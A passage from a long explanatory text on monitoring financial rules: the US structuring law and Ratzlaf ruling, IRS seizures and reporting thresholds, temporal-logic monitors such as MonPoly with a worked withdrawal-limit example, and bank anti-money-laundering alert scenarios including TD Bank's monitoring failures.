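Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. He argued that the criminal penalties applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and that he hadn't known it was illegal to split the money. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether Ratzlaf had known this, and the jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the reports, so "willfully" had to mean that the defendant also knew structuring was unlawful. The government argued that nobody structures innocently. Ginsburg replied with the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that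 a report would attract burglars or reveal the money to a former spouse. She also noted that people lawfully make one gift on December 31 and another on January 1 to stay within an annual tax limit.

Justice Blackmun wrote for the four dissenters that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, and that anyone who sets out to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. But a customer could easily know about the reports without knowing that structuring was a crime. The Treasury proposed in 1988 that banks tell their customers about the ban on structuring, but withdrew the proposal the next year.

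According to the Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision because agents had generally gathered no evidence of what defendants knew about the law. People already convicted petitioned to have their convictions overturned. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offense in September 1994, eight months after the ruling. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the reports. Ginsburg's business owner would now be guilty because she deliberately avoids the reports, even though she only wants to escape an audit.

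### Why deposits don't reveal purpose

A second owner's insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises, so he goes to the bank whenever his safe approaches that amount. He has never heard of currency transaction reports. He and the first owner both deposit $9,500 every Tuesday and Friday.

1. Their deposit histories are identical.
2. A history predicate always returns the same verdict for identical histories.
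3. The law requires different verdicts, because she is structuring and he isn't.

So no predicate on deposits can express the rule. The test for "no Send after FileRead" failed because it had no memory, and storing one bit fixed it. Memory doesn't help here, because a bank could keep a record of every deposit the two owners ever made and still be unable to tell them apart.

A monitor would have to record other kinds of events. If the first owner's sales ledger shows that she took in $14,000 and held back $4,500, that suggests a purpose, although she may have needed the cash to pay a supplier. The dissent in Ratzlaf's case described stronger evidence. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy two checks, heard that the bank would have to file a report, and canceled the purchase. An account statement wouldn't show this, because no money changed hands, so a monitor would have a record of it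 only if the teller made a note. Even then, a jury would have to weigh the note as evidence of a purpose.

Banks must file a *suspicious activity report* on transactions of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. A bank can form this suspicion from its records, often with software that searches them for patterns, without having to establish the customer's purpose, which it can't observe. But unless the bank learns more about the two owners, it has the same grounds to suspect both.

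Structuring also differs from the Chinese Wall in timing. The offense is complete at the first deposit made for the forbidden purpose, and nothing afterward undoes it, so structuring would be a safety property if the log recorded purpose. Because the log doesn't, the bank can't identify an event to block. It accepts the deposits and may report them later.

### Seizures of lawful money

A mistaken suspicion does limited harm if an investigator reads the report and drops the matter, but far more if the government takes the customer's money. Under US civil forfeiture law, the government can take property connected to an offense without convicting the owner. Ginsburg pointed out in her opinion that Congress had allowed forfeiture for structuring even if the owner did not act willfully.

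The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used this power extensively. Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviewed the seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). TIGTA examined more than 300 structuring investigations from 2012 onward, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading* (2017). The *ABA Banking Journal* (2017) reported the breakdown by source of funds, and its percentages correspond to a group of 278 investigations:

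| Source of the money | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, with no tax violation found | 231 | 83% |
| Lawful, but with a tax violation | 21 | 7.5% |
| Illegal source or activity | 26 | 9.4% |

In the 231 cases in the top row, the owners forfeited $17.3 million solely on the allegation that they had structured their deposits. Businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations, accounted for 210 of the 252 cases with lawful money, according to Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. Such businesses normally make frequent cash deposits, and some of these will fall just below $10,000.

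Congress passed the structuring law to stop criminals from laundering their proceeds, but about nine in ten of these investigations concerned money that its owners had earned lawfully. These figures don't give a false alarm rate for the rule, because structuring lawful money is still a crime. Some of the 252 owners may have been guilty of it, and the table doesn't show how many.

The IRS had begun to change its policy before the review appeared. The legal news site JD Supra reported that the agency's commissioner, John Koskinen, told lawmakers it would stop seizing lawful money solely because of structuring, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior executive's approval. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 set a stricter limit, allowing the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal a different crime. The act also lets owners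 ask for a prompt court hearing after a seizure. It did not change the offense, but it made seizure, the most damaging response, depend on a further fact, usually the source of the money, which sales records and tax returns can often establish.

### Deposits near the threshold

In October 2025, FinCEN and four financial regulators answered questions about how banks should treat customers who regularly deposit slightly less than $10,000 (FinCEN, 2025). Under their guidance, a transaction or series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is evading the currency reports. The answers create no new law, and banks must still have programs designed to detect structuring. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, advised banks to check whether their systems flag every deposit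 near $10,000 as suspicious, since they may be able to adjust such alerts to reduce false positives.

The same document clarifies FinCEN's 2000 suggestion that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a requirement to review the customer again after each report. FinCEN and the regulators said that no such separate review is necessary, provided the bank's ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch continuing activity.

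They also confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. This saves work but makes the monitor harder to evaluate, because without a record of the cases the bank reviewed and dismissed, nobody can later count how many of them were structuring.

The threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the Treasury set it in 1972. GAO calculated that inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023, and that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4 percent of the reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's search portal. In July 2026 FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told members of Congress that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, although a pending rule proposal didn't include a change (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers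 of both parties*). The regulatory threshold was still $10,000 in August.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The monitor's state would then have to include the length of that relationship. A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would instead raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. That would spare banks many reports on ordinary businesses, but a customer with $40,000 could still avoid a report by depositing $20,000 on each of two days.

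Since 2025 FinCEN has issued temporary orders lowering the reporting threshold for certain money services businesses, such as check cashers, near the Mexican border. An order in March 2025 required reports on cash transactions above $200, and its replacement in September raised the minimum to $1,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). In September 2026 FinCEN again required reports from $1,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). Section 5324 also covers evasion of these orders. A person who splits $1,500 into two payments at one of these businesses to avoid a report is therefore structuring. Outside the order's area, a $1,500 payment would not require this report, so splitting it would not evade one.

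## A 31-day withdrawal limit written in temporal logic

The Treasury wrote its rule on adding up a day's cash transactions in ordinary English, and FinCEN has since had to explain whose transactions count together. Anyone who writes a rule in a formal language has to make such choices before a program can check it. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) formalizes a fraud-prevention rule that a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The formula fits on one line, but the paper also gives a log of three withdrawals for which the formula returns the wrong total.

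### Data, quantifiers and time intervals

Linear Temporal Logic works with yes-or-no facts. A fact such as "withdrew" doesn't include a name or an amount, so a formula can't add up amounts or distinguish one user's withdrawals from another's. In a *first-order* logic, facts can include data. For example, withdraw(Bob, 9) means that Bob withdrew $9. A formula can replace the data with variables, as in withdraw(u, a), and quantify over them with ∀u ("for every u") and ∃a ("for some a").

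The formula for the Chinese Wall rule had these features too, but it depended only on the order of events. The withdrawal limit also depends on how much time passes between them. *Metric first-order temporal logic* can express this because it attaches a time interval to each temporal operator.

In this logic a history is a sequence of *time points*, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Time point i has a timestamp τᵢ and a table of the events that the system recorded there. Timestamps never decrease, but two time points can share one. With ◆ for "once" and I for an interval, the definition is

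◆ᵢₙ I φ holds at time point i if, for some j ≤ i, φ holds at j and τᵢ − τⱼ is in I

The interval [0,31) includes 0 and excludes 31. If the timestamps count days, it covers today and the 30 days before. If Bob withdraws $9 on day 5, the formula ◆[0,31) withdraw(Bob, 9) is true from day 5 through day 35 and false on day 36, unless he withdraws $9 again.

### The SUM operator

Basin and colleagues added operators for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums. Their formula for the withdrawal limit is

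```
□ ∀u. ∀s. [SUMₐ a. ◆[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10000
```

The square means "always". In English: at every time point, for every user u and every number s, if s is the sum of u's withdrawals over the last 31 days, then s is at most 10,000. The part in brackets resembles a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT u, SUM(a) AS s FROM W GROUP BY u HAVING SUM(a) > 10000
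```

| Formula | SQL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SUMₐ | SUM(a) | Add up the amounts a |
| a. | (implicit) | The individual amounts don't appear in the result |
| ◆[0,31) withdraw(u, a) | FROM W | Use the withdrawals from the last 31 days |
| (s; …) | AS s | Call the total s |
| (…; u) | GROUP BY u | Compute a separate total for each user |
| → s ≤ 10000 | HAVING SUM(a) > 10000 | The formula states the limit; the query looks for totals above it |
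| □ | (none) | Check at every time point |

The query checks a single moment, using a table, W, that someone has already filled with the right 31 days of withdrawals, while the formula includes the 31-day window itself.

The formula also applies the limit per user rather than per account. The English rule mentions an account, but the event withdraw(u, a) records only a user and an amount, so a user with two card accounts has one limit for both.

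### Why the formula returns 12 instead of 15

Suppose Bob withdraws $9 and $3 on day 5, and another $3 on day 8. He has taken out $15, but the formula gives a total of $12. It gets there in two steps:

1. It collects every pair (u, a) for which ◆[0,31) withdraw(u, a) is true on day 8. These are (Bob, 9) and (Bob, 3).
2. It adds the amounts: 9 + 3 = 12.

Bob withdrew $3 on day 5 and again on day 8, but both withdrawals produce the same pair, (Bob, 3), so they count as one. SQL keeps repeated rows unless the query removes them, so the SQL version returns 15.

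The error can be much larger than $3. A user who withdraws $500 every day takes out $15,500 in 31 days, but the formula gives a total of $500. Anyone who always withdraws the same amount, up to $10,000 at a time, can do so any number of times. The formula is precise, and a program can evaluate it without error, but it limits the sum of the *different* amounts a user has withdrawn.

Basin and colleagues considered a logic that counts how often a statement is true, but found no good way to define one. If "A or B" holds because A is true twice and B three times, its count could be three or five, and either choice can break ordinary laws of logic. Negation is harder still. They keep the standard logic and make each withdrawal distinguishable by adding its timestamp:

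```
[SUMₐ a, τ. ◆[0,31) (withdraw(u, a) ∧ ts(τ))](s; u)
```

The fact ts(τ) means that the current timestamp is τ. The formula now collects (Bob, 9, 5), (Bob, 3, 5) and (Bob, 3, 8), whose amounts add up to 15. Two equal withdrawals with the same timestamp still merge, such as two withdrawals of $300 on one day if timestamps count days. Adding the number of the time point separates those too, unless the system recorded both at the same time point.

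A transaction identifier fixes all of these cases. If the event is withdraw(u, a, id) and every withdrawal has its own id, no two withdrawals can merge. If a system logs one withdrawal twice by mistake, the two records correctly merge, whereas the version with time points would count both. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) includes such an identifier in the transactions of a similar example.

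Empty groups cause a different error. Under the 2015 paper's definition, a user with no matching records gets no total, rather than a total of zero. This doesn't affect an upper limit, but it does affect another rule in the paper, which bars users from withdrawing more if their withdrawals have exceeded their deposits throughout the past week. The formula compares a withdrawal total w with a deposit total d. A user who has never made a deposit has no d, so the comparison fails and the formula allows further withdrawals. A bank could avoid this by recording a deposit of zero when it opens each account.

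### Running the rule in MonPoly

The 2015 paper extends MonPoly, a program that checks logs against formulas of this kind. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, show how to run a 30-day version of the limit. The user gives the program the negated rule, so that its answers are the violations. With the variable names spelled out, the input is:

```
(total <- SUM amount; user ONCE[0,30] withdraw(user,amount) AND tp(i))
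AND
NOT total <= 10000
```

Here tp(i) is the number of the time point, which keeps equal withdrawals apart. The sample log has five time points:

| Day | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob $300, Dan $300 |
| 20 | Charlie $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice $6,000 |
| 60 | Charlie $9,000 |

MonPoly reports one violation, on day 30, for Alice, with a total of $12,000. Charlie's two withdrawals total $11,000, but they are 40 days apart. If Dan made another withdrawal on day 31, MonPoly would report Alice again, because it checks every user at every time point and her total would still be $12,000.

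The tool's input also differs slightly from the mathematical formula it is meant to negate. The formula has the interval [0,30), which covers 30 days, and the input has [0,30], which covers 31. If Alice had made her second withdrawal on day 40, she would have complied with the formula, but the program would have reported her.

Recomputing every user's total at each time point is slow, so Basin and colleagues also describe a faster version that keeps a running total for each user. It adds each withdrawal when it enters the window and subtracts it when it leaves. MonPoly only reports violations, but a bank could prevent them by running the check before it pays out, since only a withdrawal can push the total over the limit and the bank can refuse the withdrawal.

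### Formulas with infinitely many answers

MonPoly computes a table of all the values that make a formula true, so the table has to be finite. The withdrawal rule without the negation would need an infinite table, because it is true for every pair (s, u) in which s is *not* u's total, and there are infinitely many such values of s.

Negating a rule doesn't always help. In an example from the tool's description, a manager must approve every published report within six days. An obvious way to find violations is to ask for every report r and manager m such that m didn't approve r in time. If nobody approved the report, every possible value of m belongs in the table. The logic assumes infinitely many possible values, including names of people who don't exist. The solution is to ask only for the report:

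```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

This rewriting also changes the rule. The original formula begins "for every r and every m", so, read literally, it requires every manager to approve every report. The rewritten version requires one approval, which matches the English sentence.

Basin and colleagues define a *monitorable fragment*, a set of formulas whose form guarantees finite tables. It excludes, among others:

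- **A negation on its own.** "Not A(x)" is true for infinitely many x. "B(x) and not A(x)" is allowed, because the records of B limit x.
- **An "or" whose sides have different variables.** If A(x) is true, then "A(x) or B(y)" is true for every y.
- **A future operator without a deadline.** MonPoly can check that someone approves a report within six days, but not that someone eventually approves it.

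The test checks only the form of a formula, so it also rejects some formulas whose tables would be finite. The author can often rewrite these in a form the test accepts.

### Comparison with PostgreSQL and STREAM

Basin and colleagues compared their extension of MonPoly with PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, and STREAM, a system for querying data as it arrives. They wrote six rules in the language of each system and ran them on simulated logs. In most tests there were 500 users, who each made an average of five withdrawals a day. Over 2,000 days, the longest period, that comes to about five million withdrawals. The running times for that period, in seconds, were:

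| Rule | MonPoly | PostgreSQL | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 31 days is at most $10,000 | 48 | 1,650 | 14 |
| Same, but only while the user's limit is switched on | 50 | over 3,600 | 28 |
| Same, but each user sets the limit | 101 | over 3,600 | failed |
| Largest withdrawal in a week is at most twice the 91-day average | 110 | 3,458 | failed |
| Average number of withdrawals per user over 31 days is at most 150 | 48 | 1,650 | 19 |
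| At most five unusually large withdrawals in 31 days (100 users) | 395 | 2,099 | 59 |

The gap in running time between MonPoly and PostgreSQL grows with the log. On the first rule, making the log five times as long multiplied MonPoly's running time by about five and PostgreSQL's by about 22. PostgreSQL treats a timestamp as just another column and doesn't use the log's order. MonPoly reads the log once from start to finish, and used less than 50 megabytes of memory whatever the log's length.

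STREAM was the fastest wherever it worked, but its language has only one construct for time, a window that reaches back from the present. Other conditions need workarounds, which can introduce errors. To find out whether a user's limit is switched on, the paper's query counts how many times the user has switched it on and off, and treats equal counts as "on". But the paper also assumes that every limit starts switched off, so equal counts actually mean that the limit is off. The temporal logic version of the condition is much closer to the English "not switched off since switched on".

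MonPoly has also handled larger logs than these. In a project with Google, researchers split a two-year log of more than 26 billion events into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice.

### How hard it is to check a history

These tests cover six rules. Bauer and colleagues, who wrote the Chinese Wall formula, proved that checking a history against an arbitrary policy in their language is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Every known method for such problems can take exponential time.

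The difficulty comes from the policy. In the proof, the history only lists the values 0 and 1 for each variable, while the policy encodes a statement of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …". Each additional variable can double the number of combinations to check.

A bank usually writes a policy once and applies it to a history that keeps growing. For a fixed policy, Bauer and colleagues proved that the time needed to check it grows only polynomially with the length of the history. Their method fills in a truth table for each part of the policy, with a row for each step of the history and a column for each way of assigning recorded values to the variables. Checking can still take a lot of computation, because with 1,000 recorded values and three variables, a table could have a billion columns.

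No algorithm can check every policy if policies can use arithmetic and variables that stand for any whole number. Such a policy could require that a given polynomial equation have a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this for every polynomial equation. Bauer and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each variable take only values that appear in the history. A policy can then cover all payments that the user made, but not all amounts that the user didn't pay.

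This restriction is easy to undo by accident. Suppose a variable x may take any value for which "p(x) or q(y)" is true. If the history contains q(0), setting y to 0 makes the condition true for every value of x, so x is unrestricted and the problem is undecidable again.

### A payment of unknown amount

A monitor may also have to work with incomplete records. Bauer and colleagues give the example of an auction site where buyers can pay through another company, so that the site knows about a payment but not its amount. The policy is that every winning bidder pays the agreed price. A bidder wins an item for $100 and pays an unknown amount X. The site can ask two questions:

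- **Could the policy hold?** Yes, if X is 100.
- **Must the policy hold?** No, because X might be 80.

Suppose the policy also accepts positive feedback as evidence that the buyer paid, and this sale ended with positive feedback. The policy then holds for every value of X, so the site doesn't need to know the amount.

The same questions apply to the withdrawal limit. If a user's known withdrawals total $6,000 and the amount of one more is missing, the bank can't tell whether the user complied. If the known withdrawals already total $11,000, the user has exceeded the limit whatever the missing amount is. The three results correspond to "satisfied", "undecided" and "violated", except that the uncertainty here is about the past.

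Both questions are undecidable if the policy can use unrestricted arithmetic. Bauer and colleagues proved that a program can answer them if the policy only adds unknown amounts, multiplies them by fixed numbers and compares the results. Their method turns the policy and history into a set of equations and inequalities, which can be exponentially larger than the input.

### Events that arrive late

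Sometimes a whole event is missing because its message hasn't arrived yet. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) notes that MonPoly must receive events in order. One solution is to hold messages back and sort them first, but this delays reports of violations that the monitor could already prove.

Klaedtke (2024), in *POLÍMON*, describes a monitor that processes each message as soon as it arrives. In his example, an agent who issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. The system numbers its events, and event 4 arrives last:

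| Event | Agent | Time (ms) | Verdict | Monitor can give it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0 | Complied | event 3 arrives |
| 2 | Bob | 92 | Violated | event 5 arrives |
| 3 | Charlie | 155 | Violated | event 4 arrives |
| 4 | Charlie | 167 | Complied | event 4 arrives |
| 5 | Bob | 180 | Complied | event 6 arrives |
| 6 | Charlie | 503 | Undecided | |

When event 5 arrives, the monitor detects from the numbering that event 4 is missing. It can still report Bob for issuing two tickets 88 milliseconds apart, because nothing in event 4 could change that. But it can't clear Charlie, even after event 6 records him issuing a ticket 348 milliseconds after event 3, because event 4 might be another of his tickets. Event 4 turns out to be a ticket he issued only 12 milliseconds after event 3.

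The monitor never has to withdraw a verdict if its assumptions hold. The components that send events must be known, they must not send false events, and their timestamps must order the events correctly. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu point out that clocks have limited accuracy, so a verdict may be valid only for the timestamps the monitor received.

For the withdrawal limit, a late record can only increase the total. A monitor can therefore report a violation as soon as the recorded total exceeds $10,000, even if records are missing. It can confirm that a user complied only when all records from those 31 days are guaranteed to have arrived.

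If a monitor can't tell from numbering what is missing, it needs a limit on how late a record can be. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Reconciliation Break Real?*, studies programs that compare a company's own ledger with its bank's records and raise an alert when an expected payment doesn't appear. Such an alert is justified only from the time

D = e + W + Λ

where e is when the ledger's transaction took place, W is how long the matching payment may take, and Λ is the longest delay that the bank declares for reporting it. In one example e is 1000, W is 0 and Λ is 75, so the program must wait until 1075. An alert at 1060 is premature even if the money never arrives, because at that moment the payment could still have appeared on time.

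Sharma tested a standard way of matching two streams of records in Apache Flink, a widely used program for processing live data. The method broke the conditions for a justified verdict in 14.9 to 20.1 percent of cases. Even a monitor that waits for the bank's declared delay can be wrong, because the bank may take longer. In simulations with such delays, four other methods wrongly reported 18.3 to 23.0 percent of settled payments as missing, although at most 1.01 percent of their verdicts broke the conditions. Checking these conditions can therefore show whether the monitor decided too early or the bank reported too late.

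### What a verified monitor guarantees

Bugs in a monitor's code can also make it give wrong verdicts. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues describe VeriMon, a monitor they proved correct in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that, for every monitorable formula, each verdict VeriMon gives is correct under the logic's definitions, and that VeriMon eventually gives every verdict that no future event could change.

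The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the formula and the log, which Schneider and colleagues took from MonPoly. VeriMon was also slower than MonPoly, processing about 4,000 events a second on a test formula where MonPoly processed 23,000. They used VeriMon to test other monitors by running them all on the same random formulas and logs. In some unusual cases, MonPoly and another monitor, DejaVu, gave answers that didn't follow the logic's standard meaning.

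Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, extended the verified monitor to sums, counts and other aggregates. In October 2021 they corrected a mistake in how it calculated medians. A proof of this kind shows that a program agrees with a set of definitions, so it can't reveal an error in the definitions or in the rule. For example, 12 is the correct answer under the logic's definitions for Bob's three withdrawals and the original formula.

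## Bank alert systems for suspicious transactions

Because a withdrawal limit is a number, a program can check it exactly. Money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money, is harder to check because it depends on where the money came from and what the people involved knew, and a bank's records usually show neither. Banks must still look for it and report what seems suspicious, so they write approximate rules that describe how launderers tend to move money.

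Banks call these rules *scenarios*. One common scenario looks for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, and another looks for many senders paying into one account. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty to money laundering offenses in October 2024, describes how a large bank uses them:

1. Software runs the bank's transactions through the scenarios.
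2. If a transaction or series of transactions meets a scenario's parameters, the software generates an alert.
3. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the activity is suspicious.
4. If it is, the analyst passes the case on for further investigation or for a suspicious activity report to FinCEN.

A scenario therefore doesn't decide whether a customer broke the law. It decides which histories a person will read.

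### A scenario and its thresholds

Suppose a bank wants to find personal accounts that launderers use only to pass money along. It could generate an alert for account A on day D when

In(A, D) ≥ $10,000 and Out(A, D) ≥ 0.9 × In(A, D)

where In and Out are the total amounts paid into and out of the account over the five days ending on day D. The summary state is small, since the monitor needs only two totals for each of the last five days. The difficulty is in choosing the numbers. Four invented customers show why:

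| Customer | Paid in over five days | Paid out over the same days |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer with a large sum | $40,000 | $39,000 |
| Launderer with a small sum | $8,000 | $7,800 |
| Family that receives an inheritance and buys a car | $15,000 | $14,500 |
| Worker who gets a monthly salary and pays the rent and bills | $4,000 | $3,700 |

All four pay out more than 90 percent of what they receive, so only the $10,000 threshold separates them. It flags the first launderer and the family but misses the second launderer. Raising it to $20,000 avoids flagging the family, but also lets a launderer move $15,000 without an alert. Lowering it to $5,000 catches both launderers, but at $3,000 the scenario also flags the worker and many other people who spend their salary soon after payday.

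As with cash deposits, a longer window flags more lawful customers. A 30-day window would catch a launderer who waits a week before moving the money on, but it would also flag many households that spend nearly all their income each month.

Banks can reduce the problem by dividing customers into segments with different thresholds. TD Bank typically used different dollar thresholds for personal and business accounts, but it applied the same ones to a Fortune 500 company as to a business with one owner. A threshold low enough to flag unusual activity at the small business will generate constant alerts at the large one. The bank also had no scenarios that compared customers' activity with their own past behavior. Such a scenario could distinguish a sudden change from routine activity, but it needs a larger summary state because the monitor has to store what is normal for each account.

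Analysts' decisions show a bank which alerts were unnecessary, but not which cases it missed, because analysts never see customers who stay under the threshold. To find missed cases, the bank has to sample activity just below the threshold and check whether it would have reported any of it. If the bank would have reported enough of the sample, the threshold is too high.

In February 2018, another US bank reached a settlement, partly over abandoning tests of its alert thresholds. A senior compliance executive at TD Bank then assured an oversight committee that TD ran these tests for each of its scenarios, but TD had effectively stopped by the beginning of that year. From 2018 through 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios, according to the Department of Justice.

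### Why most alerts are false

Even a well-tuned scenario will mostly flag lawful customers if launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. If its scenarios flag 80 percent of the launderers and 2 percent of the lawful customers, they flag 800 launderers and 19,980 lawful customers.

- Launderers flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- Lawful customers flagged: 2% of 999,000 = 19,980

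Of the 20,780 alerts, 96 percent are false, although the scenarios leave 98 percent of lawful customers alone. In general, if p is the share of customers who launder money, d the share of launderers the scenarios detect and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps d at 80 percent and changes the other two numbers:

| Launderers per million customers | False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
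|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 71% |

Halving the false alarm rate halves the analysts' work but barely changes the share of alerts that are false. That share is much lower when the same scenarios run at a bank with ten times as many launderers (last row).

Human review raises the share of launderers among the customers a bank reports, but lawful customers can still outnumber them. If analysts judge 90 percent of each group correctly, they report 720 of the 800 launderers and 1,998 of the 19,980 lawful customers, so nearly three quarters of the reports concern people who did nothing wrong. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all the alerts takes more than 10,000 hours.

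People in the industry often put the share of false alerts at about 95 percent. *Project Hertha*, a 2025 report, says many banks' systems may have false positive rates "as high as 95%". The report describes a joint experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Its source for the figure is a 2024 article by Oztas and colleagues, whose title describes it as a qualitative analysis with points of view from industry. The figure is therefore evidence of what practitioners believe or experience, which is weaker than a count of alerts across a representative set of banks.

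The figure is plausible, since the first row of the table comes close to it, but many other combinations of p, d and f would give the same result. In the example, a false alarm rate of only 1.5 percent would make 95 percent of alerts false, so the figure doesn't mean that banks flag 95 percent of their lawful customers.

Any count of false alerts depends on what "false" means. A bank can count an alert as false when an analyst closes it without filing a report, but the analyst may have dismissed a real launderer. A filed report doesn't prove that the alert was correct either, because it records only a suspicion.

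### The transactions TD Bank didn't monitor

Scenarios can only flag transactions they receive. At TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, most transactions never reached them. The bank began restricting what it monitored as early as 2008. After about 2011, its software did not monitor any domestic payments through the automated clearinghouse (ACH), a network that carries payments such as salaries and bills. It also did not monitor most checks, transfers between TD accounts, and many other types of transaction.

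The Department of Justice calculated the size of the gap from January 2018 to April 2024:

| | Not monitored | Share of the bank's total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | Over 14.6 billion | 92% |
| Value of transactions | Over $18.3 trillion | 74% |

Much of this money was presumably lawful, and the excluded transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk. But a scenario can't flag a transaction that is missing from its input, however well the bank chooses the threshold.

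One laundering network deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single business account at TD and quickly moved about $120 million of it to its other accounts at the bank. The deposits generated no automated alerts because TD had switched off its scenarios for large cash activity by businesses in about 2011. It had intended to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but left them off until late 2022. One of these scenarios would have generated about 161 alerts on the account in 13 months. The transfers should have triggered TD's scenarios for rapid movement of funds, but those didn't cover transfers between accounts at the bank.

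TD also monitored some transactions with scenarios that could hardly ever flag them. In 2017 it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and in August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal customers who exceeded $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But the bank capped each customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so nobody could exceed the deposit threshold through Zelle alone, and a customer could exceed the transfer threshold only by using over 90 percent of the monthly allowance within five days. In July 2021 executives told a federal regulator that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

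Employees knew about these gaps and repeatedly proposed ways to close them. In 2012 the bank's assessment raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, but an executive rejected a proposal for new scenarios. Employees raised the problem again in 2019 and 2020 without success. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, and TD spent less on its US anti-money laundering program in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. New scenarios would have cost money to build and produced more alerts for analysts to review. From 2014 to late 2022, TD added no new scenarios and removed at least nine existing ones.

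Bank staff could see things that the software couldn't detect. Da Ying Sze, who led another network, moved about $474 million through TD and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. He deposited cash into accounts held in other people's names, sometimes while the account holder sat in the background. Several employees reported him internally, but the team that handled their reports was understaffed. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches they didn't need to send more reports on certain customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted what Sze was doing.

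In 564 of the cash reports that TD did file, covering about $413 million, the bank failed to name Sze as the person who carried out the transaction. Anyone who added up the reports by person would have attributed those transactions to several other people.

Finally, a correct decision had little effect when the bank was slow to act on it. From 2018 through 2021, TD took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. While those accounts remained open, customers moved another $5.16 billion through them.

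TD agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. Its agreements with FinCEN and two bank regulators brought the total to about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). The bank also accepted five years of probation.

### Detecting laundering across banks

Even a bank that monitors all of its own transactions has only part of many launderers' histories. Suppose ten people with accounts at ten banks each send $3,000 to an account at an eleventh bank, whose owner forwards the money to accounts at three others. Each of the ten sending banks has a record of one ordinary payment. The eleventh bank can see the payments arrive and the money leave, but it would need the other banks' records to tell whether the ten senders all received their money from the same source.

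The operator of a payment system, which carries payments between banks, has much of that combined history. Project Hertha tested whether the operator could help banks find laundering. Because no suitable real data existed, the researchers simulated a year of 308 million transactions, with 1.8 million personal accounts at eight artificial banks. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, such as spreading money across many accounts or moving it through other accounts and back to where it started. About 1 percent of the accounts were part of a scheme.

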